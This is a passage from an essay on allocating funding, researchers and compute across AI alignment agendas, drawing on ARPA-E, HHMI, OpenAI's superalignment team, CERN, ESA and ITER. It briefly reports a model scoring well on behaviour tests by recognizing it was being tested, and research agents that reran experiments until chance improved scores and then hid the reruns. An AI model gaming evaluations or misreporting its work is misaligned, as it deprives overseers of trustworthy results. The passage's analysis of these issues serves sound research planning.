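What researchers tell each other may also matter. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated scientists choosing between the old theory that a burning material releases a substance called phlogiston and the modern theory that it takes up oxygen. Eight observed only gas and eight only changes in mass. When they shared only what each theory predicted, the gas observers favored phlogiston and the mass observers favored oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they believed each theory, both groups came to favor oxygen.

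In that simulation the confident group happened to be right, but a confident group that was wrong might have spread its error in the same way. Still, a program could ask its teams each year both what they have found and how likely they now think their agenda is to be workable. A team may lose confidence even while reporting good results, and the funder wouldn't learn this from the results alone.

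### How often ARPA-E stops a project

ARPA-E's program directors review every project each quarter and rate it green if it is meeting its milestones, yellow if it has missed some but can recover, and red if it has missed major ones and may not recover. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) reports that about 39 percent of projects were rated red at least once, yet the agency ended only 25 of 440 completed projects early, or 6 percent. Nearly all of the 25 were rated red when they ended.

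After 34 percent of red ratings, the project was yellow or green again by the next quarter. Some projects recovered even after several red quarters in a row, and a rule that ended every project after two would have stopped them. However, the directors changed the milestones in at least 45 percent of projects, so some of the recoveries may reflect easier targets rather than better research.

Seventy percent of projects changed program director while under way. The National Academies found no link between these changes and early termination, although a new director has less reason to defend a predecessor's choices.

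Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, found that ARPA-E's staff changed budgets and timelines more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects the staff cut were less likely to produce early research outputs than projects that ended up a similar size without cuts. This suggests the staff mostly cut weak projects, although cuts can also disrupt the work. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management lets a funder take bigger risks at the start. Their evidence supports the idea that active management limits losses, but it can't show whether the money did more good where it went next.

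If most of a program's value comes from a few large successes, expanding what works may matter more than dropping what fails. At ARPA-E, ending a weak project a year early would typically save about $1 million, while failing to expand the one project that works could lose far more value.

Other researchers also need to know why a project stopped. A National Academies review, described in *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026), recommends that ARPA-E do more to communicate the lessons of projects that missed their milestones. In a field as small as alignment, ending one project without explanation could discourage researchers from pursuing good work that merely resembles the failed project.

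### Long grants that tolerate failure

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. The NIH awarded the grant and advised him to drop the third project. He put nearly all his effort into that project anyway, succeeded within four years, and shared a 2007 Nobel Prize for the work. He later wrote that he would have lost his NIH funding if he had not gotten strong results in time.

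In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) looked for systematic evidence that such pressure discourages risky research. They studied 73 biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private research funder, appointed between 1993 and 1995. The institute usually appoints researchers for five years and renews most of them at least once. It lets them change direction freely and reviews them leniently the first time. Researchers who are not renewed get two more years of funding while they find other support. NIH grants, by contrast, typically last three to five years, pay for a specified project, and are hard to renew after a failure.

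The comparison group came from 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied largely on NIH funding. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to those who most resembled the Hughes researchers as they were before their appointments. By their preferred estimates, the Hughes program increased a scientist's output of papers by 39 percent, and of papers among the most cited 1 percent by 96 percent. The Hughes researchers also published 35 percent more papers that did worse than their own least-cited earlier work. One would expect more papers at both extremes if the program led scientists to take more risks.

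The institute didn't choose its researchers at random, and its selectors may have spotted promise that earlier publications and grants don't show. It also gave them more money and prestige, and prestige can attract citations by itself. The higher number of flops is some evidence that the institute didn't simply pick rising stars, but the study can't separate the effect of patience from that of money or freedom.

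These findings conflict less with ARPA-E's practice than they seem to. Hughes researchers abandoned many ideas, but they chose when to do so and could start on something else without losing their salaries. The institute also judged them more strictly at the second review than at the first.

ARPA-E's method suits work in which several teams pursue a measurable target, such as tools for finding hidden goals in a model. The Hughes method suits theory, where the researcher usually knows before anyone else that an idea has failed and will admit it sooner if doing so doesn't end the grant. Under either method, the program can drop failing ideas while continuing to support the researchers behind them. A team that shows its own approach can't work should be among the first to get money for another one.

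### What would early success look like?

A milestone is informative only if workable and unworkable agendas perform differently on it. Suppose a program gives an agenda a 30 percent chance of being workable. If workable agendas pass the milestone 90 percent of the time and unworkable ones 80 percent, a pass raises that chance only to 33 percent. If the pass rates are instead 70 and 10 percent, a pass raises it to 75 percent and a failure lowers it to about 13.

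Many tests on today's models are probably closer to the first kind. A method that relies on people judging a model's answers should do well while people can judge them, whether or not it will work later. Good results can also mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, got a perfect score on standard behavior tests largely because it recognized that it was being tested. If funding depends on such scores, teams will also tune their methods to the benchmark, and agendas that have nothing to test yet will shrink.

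A method's trend across generations of models is more useful than its score on any one generation. If one method catches 95, 90 and then 70 percent of planted faults in three successive generations, and another catches 80 percent each time, the first has the better average, but the second seems likely to do better on the fourth. For a fair test, researchers would have to finalize the method before they see the new model.

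Poor results on weak models can mislead too. Debate works only if the AI systems are skilled enough to expose each other's lies, so an early failure may be due more to the debaters' lack of skill than to the method. For theory, an early sign of whether an agenda is working might be that another team uses a new concept to solve a problem it had been stuck on, or that someone proves a hoped-for guarantee impossible. Neither is likely to follow a quarterly schedule.

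Some developers have announced goals in advance. In 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, but it disbanded the team in less than one, so the research was never judged against the deadline. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that the company wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Outsiders could more easily check whether that goal had been met, though they would first need to agree on what counts as a problem and how to tell whether the tools had missed any.

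A pooled effort could require more precise milestones. For interpretability, one team might plant hidden goals in ten of the newest models and try to keep other teams' tools from finding them. The effort could decide beforehand to halve the agenda's budget if the tools find fewer than three goals, and to consider expanding it if they find eight or more. Even then, more money makes sense only if it would speed up the work.

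### How much time is left to use what the program learns?

The case for trying an uncertain agenda depends on having time to act on the result. Suppose agenda A has a 10 percent chance of producing a solution in each year the program funds it. Agenda B has a 25 percent chance of being workable. The first year of funding B produces no solution but reveals whether B is workable. If it is, each later year has a 40 percent chance of producing a solution. The program can fund only one agenda at a time, and it returns to A if B proves unworkable.

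| Years available | Chance of success with A throughout | Chance with a one-year trial of B first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 17.5% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 30.3% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 47.6% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 70.7% |

The program should stay with A if it has one or two years, and try B if it has three or more. If it might have either one year or five, trying B is worthwhile unless the chance of having only one is above about 40 percent. The time needed to find out whether B is workable matters even more. If that took three years, the trial would lower the chance of success even with ten years available.

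Current forecasts cover almost this whole range. If smarter-than-human AI arrives within one to ten years, as the AI Futures Project expects, a program working at the Alignment Project's pace would have time for zero to six full rounds.

People who expect powerful AI soon have reason to favor quick results and to spend less on finding out which slow agendas are promising. They should also want shorter grants. A five-year Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointment with two years of support afterward would end later than many of the forecast dates for powerful AI. But a program whose backers disagree about timing shouldn't plan only for the earliest date, because if AI takes longer, it will have dropped the agendas that most needed the extra years.

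One compromise is to review applied work every few months, give theorists three-year terms, and keep a small team working on any agenda the program cuts for lack of time rather than for bad results. Forecasts of AI progress can trigger a review, just as milestones do. ARIA canceled its award because of rapid AI progress, before any team could show whether the work would succeed. If progress slowed, a pooled effort should be equally ready to put money back into slower research.

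## How should people and compute be divided?

A program can move money from one agenda to another in a day. ARIA canceled its machine-learning award and put the £18 million into proof tools, but retraining machine-learning researchers as specialists in formal proof would have taken much longer. Alignment research also needs compute, and often access to models that only a few companies own. A budget that counts only money can fail to show a shortage of researchers, compute or model access.

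### What different teams need

A theory group mostly needs people. Until recently, a mathematician working on embedded agency could manage with a salary, an office and good colleagues.

An interpretability team needs engineers too, and it has to read a model's internal state, which companies' ordinary paid services don't reveal. Outsiders therefore often use open models such as Gemma 2. Computing costs vary greatly. Anthropic gives each of its safety fellows, who work on several kinds of research, about $15,000 a month in computing credits, nearly as much as their stipend of $3,850 a week, according to Granted AI's *The AI Alignment Funding Boom*, a guide for grant applicants. At the high end, building Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of sparse autoencoders, took about 15 percent as much computing as training the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

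A team that trains large models needs far more people, compute and money. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, nearly three times the Alignment Project's whole budget. Even Resolution, with its $160 million grant, plans only small and medium-sized experiments and rules out large training runs. A pooled effort of this size therefore has to use leading models that other organizations have trained.

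Outside researchers may find it harder to borrow AI companies' best models. Resolution expects the companies to keep some of these models from general release for long periods, and to refuse access to outside researchers who lack strong security. It argues that this favors one large organization, which can spread the cost of security over several agendas. Independent groups could save money in the same way by sharing a secure facility, so a pooled effort could pay for one before deciding which agendas to favor.

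### The cost of changing fields

The best evidence on how readily scientists change direction comes from the NIH, which sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for research on a narrow topic, such as brain tumors in children. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied which scientists applied for this money and how close the topics were to their earlier work.

A scientist's closeness to the topic affected the decision to apply much more than the size of the grant did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 percent for similarity to the topic raised the likelihood of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile did. Myers used these choices to work out how much funding would make a change of direction worthwhile. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) estimates about $4 million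 for a 30 percent change, more than any common NIH grant provides. An abstract of an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts the price of a "qualitatively small" change at an extra $1 million a year.

These sums aren't wasted, because the money still pays for research. Myers also found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost. The grants also changed what people worked on, though only temporarily. Compared with equally good applicants who lost because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets, winners published more and their papers were closer to the target topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. That fading would matter less to an alignment funder who expects powerful AI within five years than to a medical funder.

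Alignment researchers can probably switch to a nearby topic more easily than biologists, who may have a laboratory built around one subject. Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed methods within a year but stayed in interpretability. Moving from interpretability to formal proof would require different mathematics and collaborators, and often a different view of what will go wrong. Someone who thinks formal guarantees are hopeless is unlikely to do good work on them, whatever the salary.

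A funder can avoid some of this cost by stating problems so that outsiders can tackle them with skills they already have. Resolution says that work on heuristic arguments, an attempt to explain mathematically what a model knows, has produced conjectures in complexity theory that specialists from other parts of that field may be able to settle. The Alignment Project's grant to Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris similarly lets two economists study AI using economics.

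A funder can also cover the cost of switching agendas. Myers knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change their laboratory's focus. A pooled effort could offer a year's salary to people who want to learn a neglected agenda, without requiring a paper at the end.

### A shortage of supervisors

New researchers need experienced ones to teach them which problems are worth attempting. Resolution says a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams is one of the bottlenecks in spending the field's money. It wants 40 to 80 staff within two years and doesn't plan to hire beginners who need substantial mentoring. It admits that it may make the shortage worse by recruiting the same people as everyone else.

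Suppose an agenda has five people who can supervise. Each can train two newcomers at a time, training takes two years, and half of the newcomers go on to supervise. The agenda will have 10 supervisors after two years and 20 after four. If a funder quadruples its budget on the first day, much of the increase will go to higher salaries or hiring from other alignment groups, which adds nobody to the field.

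Close supervision can train researchers quickly. Granted AI reports that more than 80 percent of the first group of Anthropic fellows produced publishable papers from a four-month program, though they were presumably strong candidates already. More than 40 percent then joined Anthropic full-time. Organizations tend to keep the people they train, so a pooled effort that wants independent researchers should pay senior people outside the AI companies to supervise.

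### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

When OpenAI created its superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team, who said the team never received close to that amount.

OpenAI set its compute budgets every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. The team still published an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that a shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members, in May 2024.

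Most of Kahn's sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, one of the team's two leaders, voted as a board member to fire Altman. One said the team had been short of compute from the start. According to the sources, nobody else on the team had enough influence to win an argument about its share.

OpenAI did not comment to Kahn. It later told US senators that it was keeping the promise, which it said had always covered safety work across the whole company. That claim is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which introduced the team and the 20 percent in the same sentence.

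The wording of the promise was ambiguous. One source said that nobody told the team whether to expect 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of it in the fourth year. The promise also applied to the compute OpenAI had secured by a fixed date. If a company's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, 20 percent of the original amount is only 8 percent of the total after one year and about 3 percent after two. A pooled effort that accepts compute from a company should therefore get the number of hours, the type of chip and the delivery dates in writing.

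### Quotas, prices and reserves

Public supercomputing programs have long experience dividing time on scarce machines. INCITE, a US Department of Energy program, awards about 60 percent of the time on the largest supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories. Outside experts judge the science, and the computing centers judge whether the applicants' software can use the machines well. The department awards another share according to its own priorities, and the centers' directors hand out the rest, partly to teams preparing larger requests. The centers can take back time from projects that fall far behind in using it.

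EuroHPC, which the European Union runs with member states and other countries, reviews large requests for supercomputer time more thoroughly than small ones. Experts assess the science in the largest requests, while a team that wants a small, fixed amount of time to test its software only has to pass a technical check. An alignment program could copy this directly, because a panel that spends a day on a $5,000 request costs more than it could save.

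Scientists who use these programs often have to get their salaries from a different funder, so they may end up with compute but no salary, or the reverse. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, a grant program with hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, avoids this by letting applicants request money, compute and office space together or separately.

A program also has to divide compute among the teams it already funds. Suppose three teams each get a fixed quota of 100,000 chip-hours for a quarter. The theory team needs only 10,000. The interpretability team could use 110,000, and the training team has an experiment that takes 180,000 hours and is useless if cut short. With fixed quotas, the theory team leaves 90,000 hours idle and the training experiment can't run. If the teams can trade, all three get the hours they can use, and the theory team sells its spare hours at $2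 each for $180,000, which might pay for another researcher.

Trading in real money favors whoever has the most of it, which inside an AI company would usually be the product teams. An invented currency avoids this problem. In the 1960s, users of a computer at Harvard bid for time in a currency called yen, and people with more important projects got more yen. Someone still had to decide which projects were important. In the same way, a program can use internal prices to avoid wasting compute, but it still has to decide how much each agenda deserves.

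Quotas and prices also work badly when nobody can predict demand. If a company releases a much stronger model halfway through the quarter, researchers on every agenda may want to test their methods on it at once. A program could reserve perhaps a tenth of its compute for such surprises and run interruptible, low-priority jobs on it in the meantime. The person in charge of this reserve shouldn't also be responsible for other work that needs the chips. At OpenAI, the managers who refused the superalignment team's requests also had to supply compute for the rest of the company's research.

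### AI agents as research labor

An AI agent is a model that carries out a multi-step task by itself, such as writing code, running an experiment and reporting the result. Agents let a research program buy some of its labor with its compute budget.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026, agents completed 46 percent of the tasks the company's researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The mix of tasks changed over the period, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out, so part of the increase may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs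 but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up from a little over $600 in mid-August (Fortune, 2026). Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000, about the same as the Alignment Project's average grant of £450,000. A researcher who used agents that heavily would spend the entire grant on them, leaving nothing for a salary.

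OpenAI runs its own models and probably pays much less than list price. Heavy use also doesn't prove that the work is valuable. But in a survey of 101 people at the company, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Outside researchers whose grants cover only salaries and a little cloud computing may soon fall well behind those at AI companies.

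Agents have done worse when they had to produce the idea themselves. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that they had not seen. Each model could use 3,000 chip-hours, which cost thousands of dollars. The method from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

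Both models also repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reports hid or played down the reruns. Owen and Bye had to check every result. Newer models that had probably read about the human method still failed to match it, so the idea was hard to carry out as well as to think of.

### Which agendas gain most?

Whether an agent saves its user any time depends on how long the result takes to check. If a person needs t hours to do a task, an agent succeeds with probability p, and checking takes c hours, then delegating the task costs the person on average

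c + (1 − p)t

hours, assuming that the person starts again after every failure. With a three-hour task and OpenAI's success rate of 46 percent, the results are:

| Time to check | Average human time | Compared with doing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.9 hours | 38% less |
| 1 hour | 2.6 hours | 13% less |
| 2 hours | 3.6 hours | 21% more |

Agendas whose results can be checked easily and reliably should therefore gain the most. These include some kinds of theory, because a computer can check a formal proof. Resolution claims that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" when judging which automated research is promising. It has an interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound when there is a proof to check. Informal mathematics is harder to check reliably. OpenAI released a large set of AI-written mathematical results on October 6, 2026. The next day it revised fourteen manuscripts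 and withdrew three others after someone found a sign error.

A computer also can't check whether a theorem is about the right thing. A proof that a system is safe under a bad definition of safety is worth little, and Resolution itself says choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Agents should therefore help more with proving guarantees for debate, where researchers can often state the theorem they want, than with embedded agency, where they are still looking for the right concepts.

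Experimental agendas divide in the same way. An interpretability team can quickly check whether a tool found a goal another team planted, but not whether an explanation of a model's reasoning is complete. Automated researchers have already reduced alignment failures that benchmarks can measure. The reruns in Owen and Bye's test show why a funder shouldn't let the agents that do the work also report the scores. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* raises a more serious worry, that some mistakes in judgment-based research will be very hard for anyone to catch.

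### Should money follow automation?

Agents may make slow agendas more attractive by letting them finish in time. In the earlier example, the theory agenda had a 40 percent chance of working if it got eight years, but only a 12 percent chance overall, compared with 15 percent for the applied agenda. If agents cut the theory work to four years, and there is a 50 percent chance of having four years, its overall chance rises to 20 percent. The applied agenda's chance stays at 15 percent because it would have finished in time anyway.

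The same agents may also bring dangerous AI closer. According to The Rundown AI, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. If alignment theory and AI development both go twice as fast, theory is no more likely to finish in time.

Extra speed can be a reason to give an agenda less money. In the earlier two-agenda model, the best split of ten units was about 7–3 in favor of A, the agenda more likely to be workable. If agents double the research that each unit buys on A, the best split becomes roughly even, because about five units are now enough to get most of A's possible benefit, and the extra speed doesn't help if A isn't workable.

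With a budget of only three units, automation can have the opposite effect. All three units should go to A before automation, but about one should go to B if agents double B's speed. Automation is therefore a good reason to add money to an agenda that is still far short of the funding it needs, but not to a well-funded one whose main problem is that it may be wrong. Resolution argues that theory is far short of the funding it needs, since most safety research at AI companies is experimental.

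### Resolution's conditional grant

Resolution has to make these choices when it allocates its funding. It plans to run several agendas in one organization, including scalable oversight, learning theory and game theory, under research directors who can hire and set their own direction. It hopes that researchers who work side by side will use partial results from one agenda to fill gaps in another. If separate groups exchanged ideas only every six months, they would have few chances to do this before superintelligence arrived.

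Resolution will pass on part of the grant's $108 million base to other groups. The remaining $52 million depends on hiring and compute needs. Coefficient Giving encourages the organizations it funds to consider larger compute budgets and higher salaries.

Nobody could have set the right mix of people and compute in advance. If 60 staff each used agents as heavily as the median OpenAI researcher did in October, the bill at list prices would be $36 million a year, and the base funding would last three years even if it paid no salaries. Prices could fall, but use could also keep growing. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes growth in use that no grant could match for long.

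Holding back part of the money is sensible, but releasing it once an organization has hired enough people is risky, because it gives the organization a reason to hire faster than its senior researchers can supervise. A pooled effort could instead hold back a third of each agenda's budget and release it according to what is slowing the work. The money would go to compute if a shortage of chips is delaying good experiments, and to experienced people if agents are producing results faster than anyone can check them, since more compute would then only add to the backlog.

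## How do the interests of states and companies change the choice?

Governments and companies usually have other reasons to fund joint research besides wanting the results. A government has to justify the spending at home, which is easier if the money pays for local jobs, a famous laboratory or a data center that a minister can publicly open. It may also want to keep some findings from rivals. A company may hope the research will make its own models look safe or produce methods that suit those models.

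The interests of states and companies can change which agendas get money even when nobody disputes the science. A country that wants visible spending will prefer large experiments to theory, where most of the money goes to salaries. A company that already trains its models on human ratings will prefer improvements to that method over Scientist AI, which would need a new design.

### How existing joint programs decide

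Four large programs divide power between states and scientists in different ways. They are CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva; the European Space Agency (ESA); the European Research Council (ERC), which funds individual researchers; and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France.

| Program | How members pay | Who decides what to fund |
|---|---|---|
| CERN | In proportion to national income | Scientific committees recommend experiments, and a council of states controls the budget |
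| ESA | By national income for space science, by choice for most other programs | States choose which programs to join, and contracts go back to the countries that paid |
| ERC | Mostly through the EU budget | Panels of scientists, on merit alone |
| ITER | Mostly by building parts of the reactor | The members agreed in advance who would build what |

Each state on CERN's council has two delegates, one for its government and one for its scientists, but only one vote. Germany pays about a fifth of the budget but has one vote, the same as the smallest member. The think tank Chatham House argues that this structure helps protect CERN from special interests.

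In 1993 a committee of physicists chose two of three designs for large general-purpose detectors at CERN's planned Large Hadron Collider. The chosen designs, ATLAS and CMS, used different magnet systems, and both detectors found the Higgs boson in 2012. Physicists from any member state could join either team, so no country lost its place in the project when the third design was rejected. A pooled alignment effort could likewise let researchers from rejected teams join the funded ones.

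The European Research Council (ERC) has no national quotas. Universities in a few rich countries win most of its grants, and the countries that joined the EU since 2004 win only a small share. The EU runs separate programs for countries with weaker research systems, which lets the ERC keep scientific excellence as its single criterion. The lack of quotas also survives because governments settle the EU budget for seven years at a time, so a country that does badly in one round can't simply withhold its payment. Monastiriotis and Gamtkitsulashvili, in *EU’s Strategic Autonomy and Regional Development Objectives*, find that mission-oriented initiatives in industrial policy also disproportionately benefit advanced regions. Weaker members therefore have good reason to ask for a guaranteed share.

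ITER's seven members all wanted their industries to learn how to build fusion reactors, so they split up even individual components. Six of them made superconducting cable for the same set of magnets, and Europe and South Korea divided the sections of the reactor vessel between them. In 2022 ITER announced that the edges of some finished sections were too uneven to weld together without repairs. The members had hoped to switch the machine on in 2016, but in 2024 its managers proposed starting research in 2034. The division of work explains only part of the delay, because new technology and the pandemic also slowed the project.

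In-kind contributions to an alignment program would mostly be computing time, staff and access to models. These are useful, but a company that offers access to its own model also influences what researchers study. When contributors give cash, the program decides what to study.

### What do fair-return rules cost?

ESA guarantees that at least 85 percent of what a state pays into its programs comes back as contracts for that state's companies. SpaceNews reports that heads of national space agencies and company executives blamed this rule for making it harder for Europe's Ariane 6 and Vega C rockets to compete on price, but wanted to change it rather than abolish it. *Building a European competitive edge in space* (Des Dorides, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mario Draghi recommended removing the rule, while Enrico Letta suggested revising its scope. Draghi and Letta are former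 Italian prime ministers who both wrote reports for the EU.

Joint weapons programs show how such rules do harm. Bellais (2023), in *The future of cooperative programs in Europe, paradox of a hybrid market*, explains that each country expects a fair return, meaning at least its share of the money back, and names the companies that must take part. Some of these companies then have to develop skills that already exist elsewhere, as happened with the engine of the A400M transport plane. The NH90 helicopter ended up with 23 versions, though mainly because governments wouldn't compromise on their military requirements. Other joint projects went well, including the Storm Shadow missile, and purely national projects also run late and over budget. These cases are good evidence that fair return can damage a project, but they don't measure how much damage it does.

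Any loss from fair return also has to be weighed against the money the rule attracts. Eurospace, the space industry's trade body, which has an interest in the matter, argues in *Towards an evolution of the ESA Geographical Return* that the rule secures public funding that would be hard to replace. The Space Review doubts that countries with less competitive industries would keep paying without it. ESA's head, Josef Aschbacher, says in European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”* that member states strongly support it. They pledged a record €22.3 billion in November 2025 with the rule in force, according to ESA (2025). If fair return wasted a fifth of a program's money, it would have to increase the budget by 25 percent to make up the loss.

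The rule would probably cost more in alignment, because few countries have many alignment researchers. Suppose a country pays £10 million into a fund, and its good teams can use only £2 million. An 85 percent guarantee would force the fund to spend another £6.5 million there on proposals it would otherwise reject. CIFAR's contribution to the Alignment Project went entirely to Canadian projects, so Canada in effect had a 100 percent guarantee. Canada has strong AI researchers, so the cost may have been small, but the same rule could be very wasteful elsewhere.

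A milder version, which uses nationality only to choose between proposals near the funding line, would do little harm because review scores hardly distinguish between those proposals. CERN does something similar when it buys equipment. A company from a country that has received few orders can win a contract by matching the lowest bid, if its own bid was within 20 percent of it. An alignment program could also give members their return as training places or computing time, so that a country without alignment teams could build some before it expected grants.

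### The CERN-for-AI blueprint

The fullest plan for a joint AI institute is *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. It proposes spending €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, about €25 billion of it on data centers. The founding members would be EU countries and close partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada.

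Besides alignment research, the institute would build large general-purpose models, develop applications and design hardware. It would devote at least 25 percent of its computing and staff spending to foundational work, including interpretability and AI systems with mathematical guarantees. Petropoulos and colleagues expect that without this minimum, money would shift toward work with quick results. A quarter of €30 billion would be €7.5 billion, more than 200 times the Alignment Project's budget, though not all of the foundational work would be about alignment.

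Program directors would choose the projects, as at DARPA and ARIA. A program would go through these steps:

1. A candidate director responds to an open call or to a problem the institute has already chosen.
2. For three months, the director works out a plan with a panel of independent experts, who then recommend whether to approve it.
3. If the institute's leaders approve the program, they assign it to a security level.
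4. Less sensitive programs usually fund outside teams across Europe. Sensitive ones use the institute's own staff, often in secure buildings.
5. After five to seven years the program ends, and the institute publishes or licenses the results.

A board with one representative from each member state would set strategy and appoint the executive director. Each state's voting weight would depend partly on how much it paid, and major decisions would need a large majority. Companies could advise but not vote. One expert board would audit the institute's work against its mission and advise on the first programs, and another would advise on when to scale up a program or release a model.

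Petropoulos and colleagues would accept a success rate of only 10 percent, because they expect the successes to be very valuable. That suits alignment, where most agendas may fail. But they also want the institute to improve Europe's competitiveness and security from its first day, and a program with a 10 percent chance of working will seldom do that.

### Would the directors stay free?

The blueprint keeps politicians out of daily decisions and puts directors directly below the institute's leaders. Petropoulos and colleagues warn that states with too much influence over funding might favor their own industries. They still want politicians on the board because they think open political control is better than hidden influence.

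The weak point is the executive director, who can replace the other leaders but can also be replaced by the board. If votes were exactly proportional to funding and an appointment needed two-thirds of them, any group of states that provided more than a third of the money could block a candidate. An executive director who wanted another term would have reason to discourage a program that upset those states, even without being told to.

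States can also use funding to reshape the portfolio without overruling its managers. The blueprint recommends ESA as a model because its council sets strategy while its director general runs operations. But ESA's members decide separately how much to pay into each optional program, as ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025) records. European Spaceflight's *Exploration and the UK Emerge as the Biggest Losers of CM25* lists human and robotic exploration among the biggest losers in the same round that produced the record budget.

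Under the blueprint, the institute would collect most of its first three years of funding in advance, which removes much of that power. But its programs last five to seven years, so every director would face a budget negotiation before their program ended. Petropoulos and colleagues recognize that the institute needs longer commitments and point to CERN as an example.

A good test of a program director's independence is whether they could cancel an £18 million award, as ARIA did, if the winner were in the country that paid most. The blueprint's rules would allow it, but in practice the director would need funding that lasted as long as the program and an executive director whom the board could dismiss only for published reasons. Even then, the states would set the strategy, so program directors would probably have more freedom to choose teams than agendas.

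### Companies that fund research on their own systems

Four companies help pay for the Alignment Project, and at least three of them build advanced AI models. They have an interest in research that makes their products safer, but less interest in learning that their whole approach to training is unsafe.

Sponsors can affect the results of research. A 2017 review by Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence, found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reported favorable results about 27 percent more often than other studies. Sponsors can get favorable results without falsifying anything, by choosing a weak treatment for comparison or avoiding an awkward question. An AI company could similarly fund work on whether its monitoring catches planted faults, but none on whether monitoring would fail against a more capable model.

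The Alignment Project's independent panel offers some protection against this, but funders can also score applications by their own criteria, so a company can legitimately favor the research it likes. The CERN-for-AI blueprint gives companies no vote, but it would let them fund particular programs in return for part of the intellectual property. Program directors with company funding might then be able to start work more easily than those without it.

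The Health Effects Institute in Boston is a better model. The US Environmental Protection Agency and car makers set it up in 1980 to study air pollution, and for decades they split its core costs. One committee chooses the studies and a separate one reviews the results, which the institute publishes whether or not its sponsors like them. When industry disputed two influential studies that linked air pollution to early deaths, the institute hired outside scientists to reanalyze the data, and in 2000 they largely confirmed the original findings.

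AI companies can refuse researchers access to their models, whereas car makers couldn't stop scientists from measuring the air. Chatham House warns that a public institute would depend on these companies for information about the most capable systems. As well as money, a pooled effort should therefore get contracts from its company members that specify which models researchers can use and for how long, and that let researchers publish unwelcome results after a short delay to fix security problems. The program could also restrict company money to its general budget.

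### Who can review secret work?

Some alignment research involves unreleased models or methods that could help an attacker. States also have strategic reasons for secrecy. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) reports that nine governments agreed in November to protect AI technologies exposed to risks involving China.

Secrecy can make panel review much less reliable. Suppose 36 people are qualified to judge proposals in one agenda, and two-thirds of them are excluded because they work for an AI company or with an applicant. If only a quarter of the remaining 12 have security clearance, the program has three reviewers. If they are about as reliable as the Norwegian funders' reviewers, their average score will have a reliability of only about 0.5. The three may also know each other well and share the same assumptions.

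Secrecy also hides mistakes. Google DeepMind published its disappointing results on sparse autoencoders, so outsiders could question its reasoning and other teams could reconsider their own work. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wants a joint AI project with very strong security, but he argues in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that too much secrecy would reduce outside criticism of the design and could make other countries suspect a race. He suggests testing a system in which staff know only parts of the technical secrets, but concedes that this might make the project impossible for outsiders to trust.

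A program can make many of its choices openly by separating the research question from the sensitive details. Reviewers without clearance could judge the theory, the method and the result that would count as failure, while a few cleared experts checked the rest. Theory seldom needs secrecy, and Chatham House notes that some interpretability research may not need the latest models. The program should require a reason for each secret project, because a director could otherwise use secrecy to avoid criticism.

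### One program or several?

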